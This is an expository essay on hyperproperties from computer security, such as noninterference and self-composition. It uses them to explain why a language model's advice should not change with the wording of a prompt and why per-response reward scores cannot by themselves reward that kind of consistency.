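# Hyperproperties and consistency requirements across a model's inputs

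## Requirements on one run and requirements on many runs

A hyperproperty is a requirement on all of a computer system's possible runs taken together, rather than on each run separately. The term comes from computer security, where Clarkson and Schneider (2009) developed a general theory of such requirements in *Hyperproperties*. Many of the things people want from language models are also hyperproperties, because they concern how a model's answers to different prompts relate to each other.

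Suppose a user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup and asks a model what to do. In the gain wording, the user mentions a 60% chance that the investment will turn out well. In the loss wording, the user mentions a 40% chance that it will not, which describes the same odds. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) uses pairs of prompts like this one, about money and about medical treatment. If a model replies "invest" to the gain wording and "don't invest" to the loss wording, an adviser who read only one of the replies could find nothing wrong with it, since the odds are decent, the stake is large, and sensible people disagree about such decisions. The fault is that the advice changed when the odds did not, and finding it requires comparing the two replies.

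Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Question, Different Answers* that models often give conflicting answers to equivalent rewordings of factual and mathematical questions. If a question has one right answer, at least one of two conflicting answers is wrong, and a grader with an answer key can find the error in a single reply. Advice and moral dilemmas usually have no answer key, and *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) warns that two users who ask about identical facts in opposite wording may get opposite guidance, given with equal assurance.

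### Traces and sets of traces

A trace, or run, is the sequence of states a system goes through in one execution. Clarkson and Schneider make all traces infinite by letting a program that stops repeat its last state forever, so they don't have to treat finite and infinite runs separately. A system is then a non-empty set T of traces, containing the trace of every possible execution.

A trace property P is also a set of traces, namely the allowed ones. A system satisfies P if all its traces lie in P:

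T satisfies P if and only if T ⊆ P.

One of their examples is a rule that a program may not write to the network after reading from a file. Checking this rule means going through each trace from the beginning and looking for a network write that comes after a file read. Whether one trace breaks the rule doesn't depend on any other trace.

A hyperproperty H is one level up. It is a set of sets of traces, which amounts to a list of allowed systems:

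T satisfies H if and only if T ∈ H.

"In each execution, the mean response time is less than a second" is a trace property, because each execution can be judged on its own. "Over all executions, the mean response time is at most a second" is a hyperproperty but not a trace property, because whether a slow execution is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

Any trace property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P. Hyperproperties can therefore express every requirement that trace properties can, and the interesting ones are those with no equivalent trace property.

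### Noninterference

Noninterference, the founding example of a hyperproperty, is older than the term. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) proposed it in *Security Policies and Security Models* as a simple way to state what a secure system must keep apart. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing its members do affects what the other group can see. More precisely, group G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every sequence of commands from all users of the machine, the members of G′ see the same output after the full sequence as they would if G's commands were deleted from it.

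They also apply the definition to sets of commands. Suppose the commands for creating, writing, modifying and deleting a file do not interfere with a certain user. If the file did not exist at the start, the machine's output to that user will continue to show that the file doesn't exist, whatever anyone else has done.

Later work usually compares two runs directly. Security researchers call public inputs and outputs "low" and secret ones "high", and *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) states noninterference as the requirement that any two traces with the same low inputs also have the same low outputs. For programs that make random or otherwise open choices, this two-trace form goes by the name of observational determinism. It is the convenient form for what follows. (Goguen and Meseguer's version also needs the run with the deleted commands to exist,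 which would clutter the proof below.)

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, give a very small program that breaks the requirement. Here h is a secret bit and l is a variable that everyone can see:

```
if h = 0 then l := 1
else l := 0
```

The program has two traces: a, with h = 0 and l = 1, and b, with h = 1 and l = 0. Anyone who knows the program can work out h from l.

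No trace property is equivalent to noninterference. Let A be a system whose only trace is a, and let B be a system whose only trace is b. Both satisfy noninterference because neither has two traces that could disagree. Their union {a, b} is the leaking program, which violates noninterference because its two traces have the same public inputs (none) but different public outputs. Now suppose that some trace property P held of exactly those systems that satisfy noninterference. Then A and B both satisfy P, so the traces a and b both lie in P. It follows that {a, b} ⊆ P, so the leaking program also satisfies P, which is a contradiction.

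The argument still holds if we require a program with a secret bit to run for both values of the bit, which A and B do not. Suppose one program sets l to 1 whatever h is, and another sets l to 0 whatever h is. Each runs for both values of h, and neither leaks anything. A trace property that holds of both programs must contain all four of their traces, including a and b. So every run of the leaking program is also a run of a program that doesn't leak, and a test that looks at runs one at a time cannot reject the leaking program without also rejecting one that doesn't leak.

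The startup question has the same structure. The reply "Invest" to the gain wording could also come from a consistent model that always recommends investing, and the reply "Don't invest" to the loss wording could also come from a consistent model that always advises against it.

### How many runs a violation takes

Two traces are necessary and sufficient to show that the leaking program leaks. The number of traces needed to show a violation is a useful way to sort requirements.

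A trace property is a safety property if every violation contains a "bad thing", a finite stretch of a trace that no continuation can fix. For example, if a program must not write to the network after reading from a file, no later step can undo a forbidden write. Clarkson and Schneider extend this definition to sets of traces. A requirement is a safety hyperproperty if every violation contains a finite set of finite partial runs that neither continuing those runs nor adding more traces can fix. If at most k runs are always enough to show a violation, the requirement is k-safety. Ordinary safety is 1-safety, and observational determinism is 2-safety.

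Some requirements involve larger values of k. For example, a system might split a secret into k shares, all needed to reconstruct it, and be able to output a share when it runs. The requirement that it never output all k shares across its executions is k-safety, because each execution may output only one. Requiring this for every k at once still gives a safety hyperproperty, but it is not k-safety for any fixed k.

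A liveness hyperproperty is a requirement that no finite set of partial runs can refute, because there is always some system that can produce those runs and satisfies the requirement. The bound on mean response time over all executions is an example. However slow the observed runs are, the system may have enough fast runs to bring the mean under the bound.

Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. Given a hyperproperty H, let S be the set of all systems for which every finite observation could also have been produced by some member of H. Let L contain every member of H and every system outside S. The systems in both S and L are exactly the members of H. S is a safety hyperproperty because any system outside S has a finite observation that no member of H could have produced, and collecting more runs will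 not change that. L is a liveness hyperproperty because every finite observation could have been produced by some member of L. If a member of H could have produced the observation, that member is also in L. If no member of H could have, every system that produces it is outside S and therefore in L.

In practice, many requirements combine safety and liveness. Clarkson and Schneider mention a medical record system that must keep patients' records confidential and must also eventually notify patients when someone opens them. If confidentiality is taken to mean observational determinism, two runs can expose a breach of it, but no finite record can prove that a notification will never arrive.

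### Noninterference as a formula

To check requirements like these by machine, one needs a formal language in which to write them. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a standard logic for statements about the successive steps of a run, but an LTL formula talks about one run at a time. Clarkson and colleagues added the quantifiers "for all traces" and "for some trace" and called the result HyperLTL. In a survey of the field, Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes observational determinism for a system with public input l and output o as follows:

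∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

The symbols π and π′ stand for runs, and the subscript on a variable shows which run the variable belongs to. G means "at every step". The formula requires that, for any two runs, if the public input has the same value at the start of both, then the output has the same value in both at every step. Because the secret does not occur in the formula, these outputs must agree however the secret differs between the two runs.

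Small changes to the formula can make it require that outputs agree only under a condition, or that they differ. A password checker has to tell the user whether the password was correct, which reveals something about a secret. Clarkson and colleagues allow for this by adding a condition to the left of the arrow, so that outputs must agree only for pairs of runs that also agree on whether the password was correct. Finkbeiner gives the example of an error-correcting code, where any two runs that encode different inputs must produce code words that differ in at least d places.

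Generalized noninterference, a relaxation of noninterference for nondeterministic systems, uses the quantifier "for some trace". Finkbeiner's formulation requires that for any two runs there exists a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public inputs and outputs of the other. The public output may therefore vary, as long as every public behaviour is compatible with every secret. Two runs can never refute this requirement, because the third run may exist but not have been observed yet.

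### What the terms mean for a language model

For a language model, a trace is one prompt or conversation together with the model's sampled responses. The system is the set of all traces the model could produce.

Noninterference can be applied to a prompt by treating the part that should not affect the answer as the secret, even though it isn't hidden. In the startup question, that part is the choice between the gain wording and the loss wording, and the facts and the question are the public input. If the phrasing is treated as the secret, noninterference becomes paraphrase invariance, which requires equivalent answers to rewordings with the same meaning. If the user's name is treated as the secret, it becomes a form of equal treatment. Counterfactual consistency, which requires the answer to change as a changed fact warrants and not otherwise, is closer to the password checker and the error-correcting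 code.

Someone has to choose that part of the prompt, and the choice is less obvious than it looks. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses to moral questions were highly sensitive even to relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, points out that in a yes-or-no question "no" is at once a logical verdict, a particular word, and the option printed last. If a model's answer flips when someone reverses such a question, any of the three could be the cause. Huang argues that the flips come from order and wording and do not reflect a changed moral judgment. If that is right, it changes the diagnosis and probably the fix. The model still violates the requirement, though, because the requirement concerns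 outputs and the user still gets the opposite advice.

One must also decide when two public outputs count as the same. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* asks models for a recommendation of yes, no or uncertain, three ratings from 1 to 5, and a brief explanation. It is reasonable to require that the recommendations match, but not that the explanations match word for word, and one could argue either way about a rating that moves from 3 to 4. The requirement therefore needs a relation that defines which responses are equivalent, rather than strict equality, and it is only as good as that relation. Using another model to compare the responses can introduce errors. According to *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, language models that act as judges tend to turn abstentions and hedged replies into definite verdicts, so two replies that both amount to "it depends" might be recorded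 as a yes and a no.

### The same answer or the same distribution

Unlike the program with the secret bit, a language model ordinarily draws its response at random. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability p(y | x) to each response y given a prompt x, and two runs on the same prompt can produce different responses. The two-trace form of noninterference then fails even when the prompt is unchanged, so one has to decide what the requirement was meant to be.

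Consistency across paraphrases can mean that any two runs whose prompts have the same meaning must end in equivalent answers. A model that samples its answers can satisfy this only by putting all of its probability on one answer for each question. Consistency can also mean that the distribution over answers stays the same: for prompts x and x′ with the same meaning, p(y | x) = p(y | x′) for every answer y. Clarkson and Schneider treat the security counterpart of this requirement, probabilistic noninterference. A weaker requirement, similar to generalized noninterference, is that the same answers be possible under both wordings.

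The table shows these for four imaginary models that answer the startup question with "invest" or "don't invest". The last column gives the chance that a run on the gain wording and a separate run on the loss wording give different answers.

| Chance of "invest", gain wording | Chance of "invest", loss wording | Same answer | Same distribution | Same possible answers | Chance of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
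| 100% | 100% | holds | holds | holds | 0% |
| 70% | 70% | fails | holds | holds | 42% |
| 99% | 1% | fails | fails | holds | 98% |
| 100% | 0% | fails | fails | fails | 100% |

The wording has no influence on the advice of the model at 70% and 70%, as noninterference requires, yet two friends with the same problem will get opposite advice 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Whether that matters depends on the use. Faghih and colleagues accept variation in open-ended work such as summaries and creative writing, but want invariance where decisions depend on the output. For a short story, the same distribution is surely enough. For a question about treatment or savings, getting the same answer each time is closer to what people want when they complain of inconsistency. The model at 99% and 1% shows that the weakest requirement guarantees little on its own.

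The requirements also differ in the evidence needed to check them. Two transcripts can be enough to show that a model violates "the same answer", so that requirement is 2-safety. No pair of transcripts can show that one of these models violates "the same distribution", because the model at 70% and 70% meets that requirement and still gives mismatched answers 42% of the time. That model has the same set of possible transcripts as the model at 99% and 1%, so "the same distribution" cannot be expressed as a requirement on that set. It becomes a hyperproperty only if the traces include the probabilities, which Clarkson and Schneider do by letting each state record the probability of the next step. Someone who can only query the model has to estimate the probabilities by asking many times.

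### Fixing the answers can lose the requirement

Programmers often start from a loose specification and settle its open choices one by one. Each step, called refinement, removes possible runs and adds none, so the new system T′ is a subset of the old system T. If every trace in T is allowed, so is every trace in T′, which means refinement preserves trace properties. It may not preserve hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they are independent of it. One refinement of this system always outputs the secret, so its output depends on the secret.

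The same thing can happen with two answers and two wordings. Suppose a model can reply "invest" or "don't invest" to both the gain wording and the loss wording. Both wordings have the same possible answers, so the weakest requirement in the table holds. Now suppose we restrict the model to "invest" for the gain wording and "don't invest" for the loss wording. Every run of the new system was a possible run of the old one, but the two wordings now have different possible answers, so the requirement fails.

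The "same answer" requirement survives refinement, because if every pair of runs in T agrees, so does every pair in a subset of T. Clarkson and Schneider show that all safety hyperproperties survive refinement for a similar reason. But refinement can break requirements that need certain runs to exist, such as generalized noninterference, because it may remove those runs.

People also routinely fix each prompt to one answer in language models by using deterministic decoding, where the software takes the most probable next token at each step instead of drawing one at random. Suppose a model replies with a single token, and its chance of "invest" is 51% for the gain wording and 49% for the loss wording. Under sampling, the effect of the wording is almost invisible, since two runs on different wordings disagree 50.02% of the time and two runs on the same wording disagree 49.98% of the time. Under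 deterministic decoding, the two wordings get opposite answers every time.

Faghih and colleagues use deterministic decoding, which ensures that any difference they observe comes from the wording and not from random sampling. But a flip they count could reflect either a large shift in the underlying probabilities or a tiny one near a tie, and the count doesn't distinguish the two. Deterministic decoding can also hide shifts. If a model has a 95% chance of answering "invest" under the gain wording and a 55% chance under the loss wording, deterministic decoding makes it answer "invest" every time under both. With sampling, the loss wording would turn nine times as many people away from investing as the gain wording would.

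## Why a score for single responses cannot reward consistency as such

A test that looks at runs one at a time cannot catch the leaking program from the last section. Developers who train a language model by reward usually judge responses one at a time too, but with a number instead of a pass or fail. No fixed score for single responses can rank consistent models above inconsistent ones while leaving open which answer a model gives consistently.

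### Adding up scores over prompts

In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a scorer gives each response a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scorer is a second model fitted to human judgments. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it is typically a program that checks the answer, for example against the known solution of a mathematics problem. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write both methods as the same maximisation problem. For a policy p and a per-response score r(x, y), training tries to maximise

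value(p) = sum over prompts x of [ sum over responses y of p(y | x) · r(x, y) ].

The inner sum is the average score of the model's responses to one prompt, and the outer sum adds up these averages. (If some prompts come up more often than others, we can multiply r by each prompt's frequency.) Each term in the outer sum depends only on how the model responds to one prompt. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, also maximises a sum with a separate term for each example.

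### Two prompts and two answers

The derivation below needs only addition and comes from no particular paper, though the published theorems further down are close relatives of it.

Take the gain wording and the loss wording of the startup question, and two possible answers: A for "invest" and B for "don't invest". There are four deterministic policies. AA answers "invest" to both wordings, BB answers "don't invest" to both, AB answers "invest" to the gain wording and "don't invest" to the loss wording, and BA does the reverse. Let a₁ and b₁ be the scores of the two answers to the gain wording, and a₂ and b₂ their scores as answers to the loss wording. Then:

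value(AA) = a₁ + a₂
value(BB) = b₁ + b₂
value(AB) = a₁ + b₂
value(BA) = b₁ + a₂

The first two lines contain the same four numbers as the last two, so

value(AA) + value(BB) = value(AB) + value(BA).

The two consistent policies, AA and BB, have the same average value as the two inconsistent ones, AB and BA, whatever the scores. AA and BB therefore cannot both have higher values than AB and BA.

The table works this out for three imaginary graders who score replies from 0 to 10.

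| Grader | "Invest", gain | "Don't", gain | "Invest", loss | "Don't", loss | AA | BB | AB | BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Favours investing | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 16 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Swayed by the wording | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 13 | 13 | 15 | 11 |

The indifferent grader scores both answers equally, so all four policies tie. With the grader who favours investing, AA comes first but BB comes last, even though BB is just as consistent. In general, AA beats BA only if a₁ > b₁ and beats AB only if a₂ > b₂. These inequalities also put BB below both AB and BA. So whenever one consistent policy beats both inconsistent ones, the other consistent policy is the worst of the four.

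The last grader gives a higher score to the advice to invest under the gain wording than under the loss wording. AB, the model whose advice flips with the wording, then gets the highest value, so training would pass the grader's inconsistency on to the trained model.

The same argument applies when the model samples its answers. A policy's value is still a sum with one term for each wording, so A and B can stand for any two distributions over answers. For example, let A be a 70% chance of "invest" and B a 40% chance. The values of the two policies that use the same chance for both wordings (70% and 70%, 40% and 40%) add up to the same total as the values of the two that don't (70% and 40%, 40% and 70%). A score for single responses therefore can't reward matching distributions as such, just as it can't reward matching answers.

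### More prompts and more answers

With any number of prompts, we can maximise the value by maximising each prompt's term on its own. Let M(x) be the set of top-scoring responses to prompt x. A deterministic policy is optimal if and only if it picks a member of M(x) for every training prompt x. A policy that samples is optimal if and only if it puts all its probability on members of M(x). The set of optimal deterministic policies is therefore a product,

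M(x₁) × M(x₂) × M(x₃) × …,

which means that any combination of top-scoring responses is as good as any other.

The set of consistent policies is not a product, meaning that it cannot be built by choosing the allowed answers to each wording separately. If a question has two wordings and answers A and B are both acceptable, but the answers to the two wordings must match, the allowed policies are AA and BB. Any product that contains these also contains AB and BA. If the same two answers tie for the top score under each of five wordings, 32 deterministic policies are optimal, but only 2 are consistent. With ten wordings, 1,024 are optimal and still only 2 are consistent.

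A requirement with the product form lists the allowed responses to each prompt separately, so we can score each allowed response 1 and every other response 0. If every prompt has at least one allowed response, the optimal deterministic policies are then exactly those that meet the requirement. These trace properties, described in the last section, are the only requirements that a per-response score can pick out.

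### A penalty for moving away from a reference model

In practice, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a prompt x it is

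KL(x) = sum over y of p(y | x) · log [ p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ],

where p_ref is the reference model's policy. Training then maximises the sum over prompts of the average score minus β · KL(x), where the constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

One might hope that this ties the prompts together, since the penalty depends on the policy's probabilities and not just on the sampled response. But the penalty for x depends only on the model's probabilities for responses to x. The objective is still a sum with one term per prompt, and the identity goes through as before. For deterministic policies the penalty is especially simple. Always answering y to prompt x costs −β · log p_ref(y | x), so the penalty just replaces the score r(x, y) with

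r(x, y) + β · log p_ref(y | x),

which is another fixed per-response score.

The penalty does remove ties, because the penalised objective has a single best policy, in which p(y | x) is proportional to p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). But this policy can preserve an inconsistency in the reference model. Suppose the reference model outputs "invest" 80% of the time under the gain wording and 40% under the loss wording. If both answers always score the same, the best policy is the reference model itself, and the gap stays at 40 percentage points. If "invest" scores higher by the same amount under both wordings, training multiplies its odds by the same factor under both. With a factor of ten, the probabilities become 98% and 87%. The gap shrinks to about 11 points, but the odds of "invest" are still six times as high under the gain wording as under the loss wording, as in the reference model.

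A developer could close the gap by rewarding "invest" more strongly under the loss wording. If the reference model and a target policy both give every answer some probability, setting r(x, y) = β · log [ p_target(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ] makes the target the single best policy. But the developer must then decide in advance how often the model should give each answer to each question. This rewards one particular consistent policy and still ranks other consistent policies no higher than some inconsistent ones.

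### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked more generally which tasks a reward can express. Their agent is always in one of finitely many states. At each step it chooses an action, which takes it to another state with fixed probabilities. A Markov reward depends only on the current step. The value of a policy is the expected sum of rewards from the start, with later rewards counting for less.

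"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to do a task. Alice can define the task in three ways. She can name a set of acceptable policies. She can give a partial ordering of policies, in which some are better than others and some pairs may remain unranked. Or she can give a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. One example of a trajectory ordering is to safely reach a goal in under thirty steps, or else just get to a subgoal in under twenty. A reward expresses the task if the values it produces match what Alice asked for. Theorem 4.1 states that, for each of these three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses.

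A simple example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction. Any direction will do, so the acceptable policies are "always left", "always up", "always right" and "always down". No Markov reward gives these four policies higher values than all the others.

A step in another of their proofs helps explain why. If a Markov reward ranks a set of policies strictly above all others, one can turn any policy in the set into any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. "Always left" and "always up" differ in every cell of the grid, so after the first change the agent moves up in one cell and left in all the others, which is not acceptable. Similarly, changing AA into BB one answer at a time requires going through AB or BA.

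To prove the theorem, Abel and colleagues use a smaller task with two states and two actions, where the agent must choose each action in exactly one of the states. If we swap the names of the actions in one state, the task becomes "choose the same action in both", as in the startup example. Their agent visits both states within one run, whereas a language model usually receives the two wordings in separate conversations. But they note that one can add a start state from which every action leads to a randomly drawn next state, so the setting also covers random starts. For a language model, that next state would be the prompt. They also show that no reward function of the kind the theorem covers can express their two-state task, for any discount on later rewards and any probabilities of moving between states.

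Some requirements that link several prompts are easier to express than consistency. One is that the model answer A to at least one of two prompts. This allows AA, AB and BA but not BB, so it is not a product. If each A scores one point, AA gets 2, AB and BA get 1, and BB gets 0, so all three acceptable policies score higher than the unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues use an example with this structure to separate two standards. The weaker standard requires every acceptable policy to have a higher value than every unacceptable policy. The stronger one also requires the acceptable policies to tie. Consistency fails both standards. "At least one A" can meet the weaker standard but not the stronger, because if AA, AB and BA tie, the exchange identity makes BB tie with them.

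Abel and colleagues also tested how common inexpressible tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies differed from each other in more states. They caution that such trends may depend on the environments they chose. Randomly drawn tasks are also weak evidence about the tasks people care about. Still, consistency is an extreme case of this kind of difference, since AA and BB differ on every prompt.

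### Scores for whole runs

A scorer that reads a whole conversation can give non-Markov rewards, because its score can depend on the history. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by which orderings of policies each can express. One of them can assign any real number to each complete trajectory, and it defines a policy's value as the expected number. A per-response score for a language model has this form even if it depends on the whole conversation.

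Their Proposition 3.8 states that some orderings are beyond any such function. In the example that proves it, the agent makes a single choice between A and B, after which nothing else of interest happens. The designer wants the agent to choose A with a probability of at least 50% and doesn't care how far above 50% it goes. Suppose a function f expresses this. Always choosing A must be better than always choosing B, so f(A) > f(B). But choosing each half the time also meets the threshold, so it must be exactly as good as always choosing A:

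f(A) = ½ f(A) + ½ f(B).

So f(A) = f(B), which is a contradiction. An expected value changes at a constant rate as the probability of A rises, so it cannot jump at 50% and then stay flat.

The limit also affects requirements on how a model spreads its answers when different users send it the same prompt. Suppose users ask a model to flip a coin, and heads scores h while tails scores t. If the model says heads with probability p, its expected score is p · h + (1 − p) · t. If h is larger than t, the best policy is to say heads every time, and if t is larger, it is to say tails every time. If they are equal, every value of p is equally good. So no choice of h and t makes a fair coin the only best policy.

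Subramani and colleagues express the threshold by applying a function after taking the average. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the average score is the probability of A, and the designer can give the policy 1 if that average is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. The same method can reward consistency. Let "invest" score +1 and "don't invest" score −1 under both wordings, add up the policy's scores, and take the absolute value of the total. AA and BB both get 2, while AB and BA get 0. Nobody can compute this objective one response at a time, because the absolute value applies to the policy's total over both prompts. Subramani and colleagues use an absolute value in this way to express Abel's two-state task.

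They also show that "regularised" reinforcement learning cannot express Abel's two-state task. Its objective at each step includes a penalty that depends on the policy's probabilities in the current state. Their penalty is the same function in every state, whereas a KL penalty towards a reference model varies with the prompt, but the cancellation holds either way. Such a penalty can help with a single prompt, as when a bonus for randomness makes the fair coin the best policy, but it cannot make the best distribution for one prompt depend on what the model does with another.

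Some of the other formalisms in the comparison can express the two-state task because the agent alternates between the two states, so both choices are part of the same run. A temporal-logic formula can then require that A always be followed by B and B by A. But if two users ask a language model the startup question in separate conversations, there are two runs, and a formula about one run cannot compare them.

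### Is it unreasonable to want consistency?

Subramani and colleagues raise a doubt about results like these. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that preferences between lotteries can be represented by the expected values of a score if and only if they satisfy certain axioms of rationality. So if only finitely many trajectories are possible, and no score for whole trajectories can express a set of preferences between lotteries over them, those preferences must break one of the axioms. Someone who accepts the axioms might conclude that such preferences are irrational and that a better way to express them would be of little use.

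The wish for consistency violates the Independence axiom. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this axiom with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. On heads, the first coin gives you an apple and the second gives you a banana. Both give you chocolate on tails. If you prefer apples to bananas, you should prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads.

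We can treat a policy as an even lottery between a run on the gain wording and a run on the loss wording. AA and AB have the same run on the gain wording, so if AA is better than AB, Independence implies that "invest" is the better reply to the loss wording. BB and BA also have the same run on the gain wording, so if BB is better than BA, Independence implies that "don't invest" is the better reply to the loss wording, which contradicts the first conclusion.

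I think this counts against treating a single reply as the outcome, and not against wanting consistency.

The coin gives you either the fruit or the chocolate, so it would be odd to let the prize you didn't get affect how much you like the one you did. But a deployed model answers both wordings, whether for different users or for the same user on different days. If we treat the pair of replies as the outcome, the designer prefers matching pairs to mismatched ones, and this preference satisfies all the axioms. The remedy is therefore to score the two replies together. The objection still has some force for a user who asks once and never compares replies with anyone, because that user never encounters the other reply. The case for consistency then has to rest on something else, such as fairness between users.

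Bowling and colleagues explain the trouble with Abel's examples differently. They prove that a Markov reward can represent a designer's preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, which they call Temporal γ-Indifference. Roughly, adding the same step to the start of two histories may weaken a preference between them but may not reverse it. Abel's two-state task breaks this axiom because the agent's next action should be whichever of the two it did not choose in the first state.

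According to Bowling and colleagues, later work by Abel and others resolves this kind of counterexample by constructing a different state. For instance, if the state records what the agent did earlier, a Markov reward can depend on whether the next action is consistent with it. This could work for a language model within one conversation, where the model's earlier answer is part of the text. It does not help when two users ask in separate conversations, because neither conversation contains a record of the other.

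Abel and colleagues also give a counterexample in which the only acceptable policy takes a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues set this case aside because they assume that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories. For a language model, a prompt that never comes up in training is like the unreachable state. The training objective has no term for that prompt, so its value doesn't depend on how the model would respond to it. But users may well send the prompt after release, so a developer has less reason to set the case aside.

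### When a per-response score is enough

Reward-based training may still produce consistent models. If a question has one correct answer and the scorer has access to it, that answer gets the top score under every wording, and the only optimal policy gives it every time. A model that always answers 408 when asked for 17 × 24 is consistent as a by-product of being right. The policy that gives the same wrong answer under both wordings gets the lowest value, which is desirable here.

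A developer can use the same trick for a question with several acceptable answers, by picking one and rewarding it under every wording. The grader who favours investing does this, so AA is the only optimal policy. But someone has to choose an answer to each question and recognise every rewording of that question. For a moral dilemma, this also trains the model to take one side, when the developer may have wanted only to stop it from changing sides with the phrasing.

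The derivation also assumes that a policy can choose its answer to each prompt independently. A neural network computes all its answers from the same weights, so training it on one wording also changes its answers to others. If the network treats two wordings as nearly the same input, it may be unable to answer them differently, so AB and BA may not be available. Shared weights could also make answers less consistent. For example, if the network has learned from other prompts to be cautious when failure is mentioned, because caution is usually right there, it may carry that caution over to the loss wording.

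Pres and colleagues accept that training on single responses at scale may produce consistency, but argue that this requires regularities in the process that generates the data, a sufficiently expressive model and good coverage in the training data. They doubt that coverage will improve enough, because developers have nearly used up the data they can easily obtain, while problems with robustness, flattery of the user's opinions and factual consistency remain common. These problems are evidence that such training has not been sufficient so far, but they don't show that the exchange identity is the cause. For example, Faghih and colleagues found that models gave conflicting answers to factual and mathematical questions. Those questions have right answers, so a score for correctness already has a consistent optimum, and the models must have fallen short of it for some other reason.

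The identity also does not apply when the reward for a response depends on other responses. For example, *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) combines a reward for each correct answer with a second reward for agreement across reordered versions of a prompt.

### Where the limit matters

This limit matters most when several answers are acceptable. If they all get the same score, training does not favour matching answers, and if their scores differ even slightly, that difference can decide the outcome. Suppose a grader gives "invest" 7.1 and "don't invest" 7.0 under the gain wording, and the reverse under the loss wording. The only optimal policy is then AB, which invests under the gain wording but not under the loss wording, even though the scores differ by only 0.1. A developer who reads the scores one by one would probably not notice anything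 wrong.

Comparing responses also matters when nobody knows the right answer. For an open research question, a scorer might have to judge how well a response argues, and there may be good arguments on both sides. Two contradictory responses could then both score highly even though at least one is wrong. Comparing them would reveal that there is an error without anyone having to know which response contains it. Forecasts are partly an exception, since scoring rules can grade them once the outcome is known.

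The limit can matter even when the right answer is known, because training may stop before it reaches the optimum. Subramani and colleagues give this as a main reason for studying how an objective orders all policies, not only which one it ranks highest. A score for correctness gives two equally accurate models the same value, however often each contradicts itself. It can also reward a change that makes a model less consistent. Suppose A is correct and scores 1, B scores 0, and the model starts out answering B to both wordings, for a value of 0. If training corrects the answer to the gain wording first, the value rises to 1 and the model contradicts itself. The value reaches 2 and the contradiction disappears only when training also corrects the answer to the loss wording.

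## Scoring several runs together

A scorer must read at least two responses together to reward them for matching. People who verify programs faced a similar obstacle, because most of their tools check requirements on single runs, and they got around it by combining two runs into one.

### Two copies of one program

Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, start from noninterference as a requirement on any two executions of a program and restate it as a requirement on every single execution of a larger program. To build the larger program, one copies the original, gives every variable in the copy a new name, and runs the original followed by the copy. For the leaking program from the first section, the result is:

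```
if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 0;
if h′ = 0 then l′ := 1 else l′ := 0
```

The two halves share no variables, so neither can affect the other, and one run of the whole contains two runs of the original. Noninterference becomes the requirement that if l = l′ at the start, then l = l′ at the end. A run that starts with h = 0 and h′ = 1 ends with l = 1 and l′ = 0, so this single run exposes the leak. This technique is called self-composition.

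At the time, a common way to enforce noninterference was a type system, a set of rules that a tool applies to a program's text without running it. Barthe and colleagues object that type systems reject many secure programs. For example, a rule against setting a public variable inside a test on a secret would reject "if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 1", which leaks nothing. Self-composition lets one use Hoare logic instead, a standard system for proving that if one condition holds before a program runs, another holds afterwards. With it, one can easily prove that two copies of this program always end with l = l′ = 1.

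Changing the starting condition changes the requirement. Barthe and colleagues do this for a PIN check, which is like the password checker in the first section. The two copies start only with codes that are both right or both wrong, and they must end with the same output.

A verifier checks a k-safety requirement using k copies of the program, which need not run one after another. *Reductions for Automated Hypersafety Verification* (2019) treats running them in sequence as just one option. The order affects how hard the proof is, so *Property Directed Self Composition* (2019) presents an algorithm that searches simultaneously for a proof and for a rule about which copies move next. Suppose a program multiplies two public numbers by repeated addition. If the first copy finishes before the second starts, the verifier must prove that each copy computes the product. If the copies take turns,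 it only has to check that their running totals match after each addition.

### A score for pairs of responses

The same construction works for rewards. We can treat the gain and loss wordings as one combined prompt and the two replies as one combined response, which scores 1 if the replies match and 0 if they don't. Fixed scores for the individual replies can't give AA and BB a value of 1 and AB and BA a value of 0.

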